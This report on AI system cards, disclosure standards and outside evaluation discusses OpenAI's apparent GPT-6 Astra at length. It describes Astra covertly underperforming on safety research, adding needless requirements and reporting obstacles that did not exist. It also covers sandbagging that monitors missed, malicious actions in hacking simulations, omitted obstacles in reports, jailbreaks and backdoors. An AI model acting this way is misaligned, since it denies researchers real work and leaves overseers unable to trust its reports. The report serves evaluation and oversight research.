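The rating did not prevent the release, but under OpenAI's rules it meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards. There is much less public evidence about those safeguards. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on them, including details that could help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the report to make a recommendation, and the leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Four private firms, which the card doesn't name, had looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to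 help with attacks, and the company made changes to counter them.

Outsiders therefore have reasonable evidence that Astra is dangerous in the wrong hands and some evidence that it is hard to misuse, but they cannot see how OpenAI weighed the danger against the safeguards. The card does not include the probability of a successful attack that the company would tolerate, or an account of any disagreement in the Safety Advisory Group. Some secrecy about the safeguards is justified, but the same reason does not justify withholding how much risk OpenAI was willing to accept.

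### Late and missing cards

In 2025 developers released several important models without a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental and that documentation would come with general availability. This is a weak reason when the public can already use the model, because someone seeking help with an attack can use an experimental model too.

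OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. This is a better argument, since a weaker model is unlikely to introduce a new danger. But readers need test results to confirm that the model is weaker, and coding scores in a launch post aren't enough. Ask Sage still lists the smaller versions, GPT-4.1 Mini and Nano, as having "no formal card".

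xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a short card in August. In the meantime Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not shared the results. Campsie and colleagues consider Grok 4.6, from August 2026, the first Grok model with extensive documentation.

By late 2026, it had become unusual for a leading model to have no card. Free Systems' index covers 28 models from nine developers, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI and DeepSeek. Smaller models, though, often share the card of a larger model in the same family. For example, OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on September 22, the day it released them.

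A shared card is reasonable for capabilities. OpenAI skipped the Critical biology tests for Luna because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the easier ones. A shared card is less reasonable for safeguards, because a weaker model may also be easier to trick. Astra responded safely to jailbreaks about high-risk biology 97.3% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 85.8% and Luna 73.8%. OpenAI published these figures separately. Otherwise, readers could not have known that Luna gave unsafe answers about ten times as often as Astra.

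Cards also tend to accompany releases, so the public may learn little about a model that fails its safety tests. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays the reasons that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave The Wall Street Journal. The model was more capable than its predecessor but less reliable in describing what it had done, and it sometimes continued without permission or turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe. Outside experts could learn a lot from a full account of such a case, because it would show what behavior the company considers too unsafe to release.

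### GPT-6 Astra after launch

On launch day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that Astra was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol". It cited the new alignment tests and the replays of staff tasks, in which Astra had received about half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI went further in its publicity, calling Astra the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", according to the AI news site Transformer.

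OpenAI qualified the claim six days later, stating in the card that a lack of observed failures does not prove that a model is reliable in other settings. It added that readers should weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the signs of test awareness and the limits of monitoring. It also removed a chart it considered confusing, which compared how often the models reasoned about their graders. A change log at the top of the card records these changes but doesn't show the old chart.

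Evidence against the claim came in October from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. AISI had placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be accessible by accident. The September card reported that Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more clearly. It gave no figure for Sol. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that in a separate AISI evaluation Astra, the newer model, completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, more than four times Sol's rate of 6.3%. Astra sometimes recognised that the exercise was a simulation, so the figures may overstate how often it would attack a real project.

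On November 4, OpenAI published a report on a different failure, in which Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes the report at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions, add needless requirements and report obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, an attempt to measure sabotage by AI models, was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

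To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, reports that only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like work to make AI more capable. OpenAI scored the results against a checklist that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the other, while Sol showed essentially no gap.

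OpenAI then removed different groups of runs to find out where the gap came from. The gap was still 5 percentage points without the open refusals, and 4.7 points without the runs in which Astra also wrote down a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run in which the model expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests Astra was uneasy about tasks such as training other models to evade monitoring, and held back instead of refusing. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits that explanation. OpenAI found no sign of a plan to obstruct safety research, but it could not rule out motives the model never wrote down.

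The September tests were poorly suited to finding this because most of them counted cases in which a model overstepped, by breaking a rule or attacking the wrong server. A model that quietly does too little breaks no obvious rule, and its unfinished work looks like an honest failure. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it too. AISI had looked specifically for sabotage of safety research before the launch and found none, which shows how much a result of zero depends on which kinds of sabotage the testers look for.

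The card had included some warning of this blind spot. OpenAI had told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI wrote that if Astra ever underperformed covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably." A careful reader in September could have concluded that the company's evidence of good conduct was weakest for work that a model deliberately does badly. But the card presented this as something Astra could do when instructed, and contained no indication that staff had seen anything like it in ordinary work.

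According to IT之家, OpenAI first learned of the problem on August 20, two weeks before the launch. At that point the company had complaints from researchers but had not measured an effect, and nobody could expect the card to include an experiment that might not yet have existed. OpenAI could still have mentioned the complaints in the card, since they bore directly on the claim that Astra was better aligned than Sol, and outside testers could have looked into them.

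OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the November result, which was embarrassing and would have been hard for outsiders to obtain. Outsiders could have run the paired coding tasks through the public product if they had thought of it, but they had no access to staff complaints, the model's full reasoning or the earlier versions that showed the gap growing from almost nothing during reinforcement learning.

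The card for the next public version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out later in November. OpenAI found that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work, according to the card as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and it was OpenAI's first public model to be rated High for speeding up AI research. OpenAI was therefore releasing a model that was better at AI research, including safety research, but reported less completely on its own work.

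## Two measurements of what developers disclose

A reader of the GPT-6 Astra card can judge what OpenAI included, but will struggle to notice what is missing without a list of what a good card should contain. Two groups of researchers have written such lists and assessed companies against them. One list covers only tests for chemical and biological dangers, while the other covers a company's conduct much more broadly, from training data to whistleblower protection.

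### A checklist for chemical and biological tests

The narrower list is STREAM, a reporting standard that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). The eight authors include staff of METR and SecureBio, which test AI models, and of GovAI, which studies AI policy. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups and applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score.

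| Group | Criteria | What a company should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test concerns, the scores that would rule it in or out, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards that were switched on, and the methods used to get the best performance |
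| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no such comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any disagreement about it |

An assessor awards one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Half a point requires everything STREAM lists as the minimum, and a full point also requires most of the further detail. On uncertainty, for instance, a company gets half a point for giving a margin of error and a full point if it also states how many times it ran the test. The assessor scores the first five groups of criteria separately for every test and the last group once for the whole report.

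McCaslin and colleagues think a report gives outsiders enough to examine the tests properly only if it satisfies every criterion that applies. Satisfying them all would not show that the model is safe or that the tests were good, because a company could do so by describing a poor test thoroughly. Readers would then at least be able to see that the test was poor.

Information in any other document does not count. This means readers don't have to search for it, but it can make a company that splits its safety material across several documents, as Google does, look more secretive than it is.

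### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published too little to compare. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to fit it.

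Two analysts usually scored each test independently, and the three authors then settled any differences. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment. Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so the authors counted 23. At least one report met 16 of these at least partly, and eight fully.

Individual tests scored much lower than this combined figure. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 on a set of long biology questions. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

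The companies often left out information that a competitor reported. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with problems in laboratory experiments. Only Google gave confidence intervals for its result, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

Google's results look very different when compared with human scores. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

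The version of a test matters too. OpenAI gave o3 the virology questions in a form with one correct answer to pick, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended form, which requires picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier form had hidden progress in a dangerous skill, and a reader of OpenAI's report alone would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report.

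None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. No company gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic did publish thresholds for individual tests, but it did not say how it would combine the results into a verdict. This is a serious gap for outside experts, because a company that has not said in advance what would count as dangerous can explain away almost any score.

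Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for later reports. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight companies tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but does not use STREAM. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and the Astra card fits that impression. However, the card does not describe any disagreement among OpenAI's staff, which is one of the STREAM criteria.

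### Why the number of questions matters

A reader may be unable to tell whether a model stayed below a danger threshold if even a seemingly trivial detail is missing, such as how many questions a test contained.

Suppose a company decides that a score of 85% on a biology test would call for stronger safeguards. Its model scores 80%, and the company reports that the model is below the threshold. If the test had 50 questions, the model answered 40 correctly. On another 50 questions of the same kind it would probably score a little higher or lower. For a share *p* of correct answers to *n* independent questions, the usual measure of this variation, the standard error, is

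√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times as large, or about 11 percentage points either way. The model's true level could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%, so the company has not shown that it is below 85%. With 500 questions, the margin would be 3.5 points and the range 76.5% to 83.5%, all below the threshold. A reader who knows only the 80% score cannot tell which case applies.

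Even 11 points may be too optimistic, because the formula assumes the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same experiment, one error about that experiment may lead a model to get all ten wrong. Running the same 50 questions many times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but a different set of questions might still have been easier or harder.

Small tests are common in this field. One of Anthropic's tests for Claude 4 was a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. Astra's 63% on the 60-question laboratory test in its card has a margin of error of about 12 points, so even the top of that range is below the 80% threshold. Chance therefore mattered less than OpenAI's decision to count refusals and partial answers as correct. Readers can work this out only because OpenAI published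 the numbers.

### The Transparency Index

Biological tests are a small part of what companies could disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards.

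Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers collected public information with some help from an AI agent. Two people scored every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then object or add information. The companies' replies raised scores by almost 10 points on average.

The table shows each company's total, with the percentage of points it earned on three of the topics.

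| Company | Weights of main model | Total out of 100 | Computing power | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | Closed | 72 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 66 | 22% | 60% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Closed | 46 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | Closed | 41 | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | Closed | 39 | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | Closed | 35 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
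| DeepSeek | Open | 32 | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | Open | 31 | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Open | 26 | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Closed | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | Closed | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Closed | 14 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The total score is a poor way to judge a release because it gives a company's water consumption and organisation chart the same weight as its tests for severe risks. Writer, which sells models to businesses, scores more than twice as high as OpenAI, but OpenAI discloses more about risks and safeguards. IBM is ahead or level on all three topics, so a company can disclose a lot about training without disclosing less about safety.

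Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do. Only four, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, while evidence of risk may lead to lawsuits. Only IBM published the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

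### Why the average fell

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 in their abstract. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported the fall in October 2026, when the 2025 edition was still the latest, and advised caution because the criteria had changed.

The set of companies also changed, which accounts for about 11 of the 17 points by which the mean fell. Five of the 14 companies scored in 2024 were not in the 2025 edition. The nine that remained averaged about 55 in 2024 and about 49 in 2025, which accounts for the other six or so points. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged less than 22 and pulled the 2025 mean down to 41.

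It is harder to tell how much of that six-point fall reflects less disclosure, because the criteria also changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised and only nine were unchanged. Several became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model as capable of "text generation", but the new rules require it to list the skills it specifically trained the model to have. Separating the two effects would require rescoring the 2024 disclosures under the 2025 rules.

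The six-point average fall also combines large rises and large falls. IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, despite the stricter rules. The average for the other seven companies fell from 54 to 39, with Meta losing 29 points and Mistral 37. Mistral switched from a main model with downloadable weights in 2024 to one without them in 2025.

Scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the exercise. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) first asked companies to submit reports for *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58 in about six months. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The share of approached companies that agreed to submit a report then fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies that wrote their own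 2025 reports averaged 54, and those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Some of this gap reflects information that outsiders could not find, and some probably reflects companies that did not want to share much anyway.

Some companies disclosed less than before in answer to the same questions, which is better evidence of a decline in openness than the fall in the average. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed that it had trained its main model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. In 2025 neither company gave the equivalent information. Meta had disclosed that it used 16,000 processors of a particular type, but for its next main model it gave the type and total processing time without the number of processors.

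### Open weights without open data

A company that publishes a model's weights may still withhold other information. The five companies with open-weight main models averaged 50 points, against about 35 for the other eight, but IBM accounts for much of the difference. Without IBM, the open-weight average is only about 39. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models were probably the best known, averaged 30.

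The weights reveal details such as the model's size and structure. Four of the five open-weight developers earned 75% of the points for information about the model itself, and the fifth, IBM, earned all of them. Google, OpenAI and four other companies with closed models earned none. But the weights do not reveal where the training data came from, and a developer can publish them without reporting any safety tests. Alibaba earned no points on risks or on safeguards in the model, even though anyone could download its model and remove whatever safeguards it had.

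More recent releases have not closed the gap in disclosure about training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of open source. Full openness is possible, though, as Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a model's weights, data and training code.

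A model's training data affect how outsiders should interpret its safety tests. If a model fails questions about dangerous viruses, the developer may have removed that subject from the training data, or the model may have learned the subject and then been trained to refuse. Someone with the weights could probably undo the refusals quickly, but teaching the model the missing subject would take more work and suitable material. A description of the data would help an expert tell these cases apart before running expensive experiments.

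### Details that could help an attacker

Companies reply that some details are dangerous to publish, which is clearly true of parts of a biological test. A sample question might name a promising way to make a virus more harmful, and a full account of elicitation might show people how to get such answers from a model.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company black out the dangerous words in a sample question but leave enough for readers to see how hard it is. Their invented example is a request for a detailed protocol for altering a virus, with the virus and the altered trait removed. If even that would reveal too much, the company can show the full material to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in its report. Under STREAM, the company then gets the same credit as if it had published the detail.

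The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by large AI companies, has proposed three tiers of disclosure, which would let a company share sensitive details with a smaller group instead of choosing between publishing them and telling nobody. Readers must still trust that group and know what it saw, since an institute that received a summary can vouch for much less than one that received every prompt and answer.

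Security is a weaker justification for most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found. It is hard to see how an attacker could use the number of questions in a test, the margin of error or the average score of human experts. It also wouldn't help an attacker much if the company stated in advance which results would change its conclusion, though this would make an awkward result harder to dismiss.

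Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, which they sometimes mix with security reasons. Google told Wan and colleagues that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could expose trade secrets and help bad actors work out how its models are built. Anthropic was more direct, describing the information behind 27 of the 100 indicators as proprietary. Companies are entitled to protect their trade secrets, but the fact that information is a trade secret is not evidence that publishing it would be dangerous. Both companies did disclose measures against the theft of their weights, even though security would have been a more plausible reason for secrecy there.

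### Evaluation Cards

STREAM and the Transparency Index both take a lot of human work. The 2025 Index took its team a year, and the STREAM comparison covered only three reports. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating part of this work. Its system collects published test results from existing databases, matches different names for the same model or test, and puts the results into a common format.

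Four signals on each card show whether the result includes the settings needed to repeat it, how complete the documentation is, who reported the result, and whether it can fairly be compared with others. The system also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, actually refers to accuracy on the advanced section of a version called MATH-500.

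Reuel and colleagues applied the system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the model and test combinations. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. An unconfirmed score is therefore weak evidence, even if the organisation that produced it was honest.

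Developers reported test settings less often than outsiders did. Where both reported on the same test, outsiders filled in 16.6% of the required fields and developers filled in none. Some of these fields may be blank because the databases are incomplete, since a company may have given a setting in a long document that nobody has added yet.

Automation makes it possible to follow thousands of models, which no team of analysts could do by hand. But an automated check that a field is filled in does not show whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a dangerous ability. STREAM at least calls for a description of those efforts. Evaluation Cards also leave out steps that companies do not normally publish, such as trial runs and what the testers committed to in advance, so an expert could not use them to find out whether a company moved its danger threshold after seeing the score.

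## Testing by outside evaluators before release

Even if a company meets every STREAM criterion, readers still depend on its own testers, who may have missed a danger or not tried hard enough to find it. Outside evaluators can repeat the company's tests, add their own and reach a different conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which gives the companies' view, lists similar benefits: confirmation of their claims, independent methods and extra expertise.

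Before release, the company chooses which version evaluators receive and how long they keep it, and it may have a say in what they publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and companies did not always name the evaluators they had used. The UK AISI, which runs such tests itself, considers the science too immature for an outside test to certify that a system is safe. A good test can still answer narrower questions, but how many it can answer depends largely on the terms of access.

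### The limits of asking questions

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues argued that testers with only black-box access will miss serious problems. These testers can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and their own assumptions shape the ones they write. Black-box tests are also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains one string of eight letters, a tester would have about 209 billion strings to search. Testers who know little about how the developer built a model may also misjudge why it gave an answer. Casper and colleagues therefore wanted auditors to have white-box access and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training methods.

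The argument for giving evaluators deeper access applies much more strongly to reassuring results than to alarming ones. If a tester gets working attack code out of a model, the model can write it, whatever the level of access, but a tester who gets none may have prompted the model badly. Deeper access mainly makes it more believable that a danger is absent, which is usually what a company needs to show when it releases a model.

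### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale for describing evaluators' access to a model, the information they get about it and the time they have to test it. The scale combines these three factors into Access Levels 1 to 3 (AL1 to AL3), and each level includes everything in the one below.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Black-box: prompts and answers, the written reasoning, a version without refusals, filters on or off | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each word, and the filters' responses | White-box: adds the model's full internal activity, training towards any goal the tester sets, and direct access to the filters |
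| Information | Subjects included in and excluded from training, standing instructions, details of the safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Adds tool settings and detailed descriptions of internal test methods | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
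| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

The scale is meant to clarify the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues think the code requires at least AL1. Developers have often given evaluators less. Evaluators had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra.

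At AL1, an evaluator testing the imaginary chatbot that broke into 13 of 20 practice servers could tell refusals from real failures on the other seven. But the evaluator could not rule out skills that a little extra training would bring out, and would have to take many of the company's statements on trust. When METR tested GPT-5, for instance, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. That assurance is useful, but it doesn't show what those results were.

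At AL2, the evaluator could train the chatbot on hacking exercises and count again, which gives a better estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. Reading the probability of each word also makes rare behaviour easier to find. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of never seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities may find it after a single request. This works less well for long answers, because the same dangerous advice can be worded in many ways. An AL2 evaluator may also miss a backdoor or a model that deliberately does badly. They can judge the company's test methods but can't check its results against the full records.

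White-box access at AL3 lets the evaluator work on the model's internals. The evaluator can use gradients, which measure how small changes would affect the output, to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards. The evaluator can also alter the model's internal activity to see whether a hidden skill appears, or train a simple detector, called a probe, to look there for signs of deception. Probes might help where the model's written reasoning is a poor guide, as it was when GPT-6 Astra deliberately got questions wrong. With full internal reports and transcripts, the evaluator can also find out whether the company chose its published results selectively.

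The evidence for these methods comes from open models. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had not tried white-box access on a closed model by January 2026, so the benefits expected for the most capable closed models have yet to be shown. Even at AL3, an evaluator can't prove that a danger is absent, since a probe may miss forms of deception its makers did not anticipate. Evaluators also can't determine from access alone how much risk is acceptable.

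A company can partly make up for limits on one kind of access by giving evaluators more of another. For example, evaluators who can see word probabilities need fewer runs, and so less time. But a complete list of the training data would hardly help a black-box tester find a backdoor, and an evaluator with one week can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports. During a longer evaluation, the developer may also keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested. Charnock and colleagues believe companies could offer AL2 now without significant security risks.

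### SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. That period contained six weekdays, less than a third of the time in AL1. OpenAI switched off its biology filter for the tests, but the model kept its trained refusals. The results below are for the later version.

| Test | What it covers | Result | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
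| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on practical laboratory problems | 52.0%, above every expert tested | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2%, above every expert tested | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on especially dangerous viruses | 64.7%, above every expert tested | 0.1% |
| World Class Bio | 96 questions on very rare knowledge | 53.2%, above every expert except one who answered only two questions | 4.9% |
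| ABC-Bench | Three tasks, such as designing DNA fragments or programming a laboratory robot | Above the median expert, but not the best of any model | 23% on one task, in whole or in part |
| ABLE | Nine tasks in designing proteins with specialist AI tools | Level with leading models when it did not refuse | High on most tasks |

The scores on the knowledge tests are strong evidence of the model's knowledge. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to outscore every expert who had taken the virology test, though experts often answered only some of the questions. SecureBio reports a margin of error of 0.3 points for that score, which appears to cover only the variation between repeated runs. A 95% margin that accounted for the choice of questions would be about 5.5 points on 322 questions.

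SecureBio could conclude much less from the protein-design tasks because the model refused so often. On the planning task, the model began every run by refusing, but in many runs it then described an "alternative" that met many of the requirements for the forbidden plan. An assessor who counted these answers as refusals would record them all as safe, while one who excluded them would discard evidence of the model's ability.

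Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two versions. They found that the models usually withheld practical details but offered high-level direction. SecureBio thought these answers would probably be of limited help to novices but could be useful to experienced people. The models sometimes refused less firmly when given a harmless-sounding reason for a request. SecureBio did not test jailbreaks systematically, and because the filter was off, it could not tell how often the released product would refuse. An expert judging the release would therefore learn a lot from this work about the model's knowledge but very little about whether its safeguards would hold.

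SecureBio published these findings itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also has a section on SecureBio's evaluation, but it is less than a page long, so readers need SecureBio's report for a full account.

OpenAI gave the group better access to its next model, supplying a "railfree" version without the filters or trained refusals, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The extra access mattered most on a task in which the model had to design genetic sequences that get past DNA suppliers' safety screening. The version intended for launch refused outright, so a tester with only that version would have learned nothing about the model's ability to do this. The railfree version usually found a way past one commercial screening program, although the method was already known and would be inconvenient in practice.

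SecureBio's tests of Sol's safeguards gave a useful warning, but they took place only after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of organisations on June 26. Sol answered 99% of safe biology prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse more than 90%.

The report on Sol puts Sol's score of 68% on World Class Bio about nine points above GPT-5.5's. That implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, which is hard to reconcile with the 53.2% SecureBio measured in April. A different model version or test setup might explain the gap. If the released model was stronger than the one tested in April, the April score understated the capability of the model the public received.

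### Who controls the results

SecureBio follows AEF-1, a 2025 standard that it helped write. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, and sets minimum conditions for independent testing. SecureBio says it asks for model versions without filters or safety training, and must state in its public report if its access was insufficient. It chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Some companies pay the costs of a test and others pay nothing, but no payment may depend on the findings, and SecureBio discloses the funding either way.

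The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it can't have unfavourable results removed. SecureBio may also withhold details that would help someone cause harm. It must state whether any removal materially affects its conclusions.

METR (2026) worked on different terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final and railfree versions, the raw chain of thought and answers to questions about the company's risks. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR disclosed this at the start of the post, so readers know about the condition but can't tell whether it changed anything. OpenAI had good reason to have lawyers or security staff check the draft for the sensitive information it had shared, but much less reason to give its communications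 team a veto.

AEF-1 can't remove an evaluator's dependence on the company, which decides whether to invite the evaluator back. *Frontier AI Auditing* identifies this reliance on the company's goodwill, and sometimes on its funding, as a potential conflict of interest. Common expectations might make it harder for a company to pick the most accommodating evaluator. Governments have started to set some of their own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the EU, offers guidance to third-party evaluators in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

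### Auditing the whole company

An evaluator can assess a model correctly and still misjudge the danger its developer poses. A chatbot might pass every test while the company's staff use a stronger version with fewer restrictions. The company might relax the chatbot's filter a week after the test, or connect it to tools that make a harmless skill dangerous. It might also protect the public product well but store the model's weights where a thief could reach them.

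*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes audits that cover a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give. The audit costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangers that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documentation | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
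| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; secret training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
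| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, even in small training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody yet knows about |

At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff about how they make decisions in practice, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control and could one day help rival countries verify an agreement on AI.

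AALs do not correspond to access levels, despite the similar names. An AAL-1 audit includes the model's raw scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues class as grey-box access. A company could grant AL3 access to one model and still fall far short of an AAL-3 audit, because the evaluators would know nothing about its other models.

The lower levels are the more useful part of the proposal for now. In January 2026 the paper described AAL-1 as achievable and counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. The paper suggests they could become feasible in 2027 at the earliest, if serious investment began soon.

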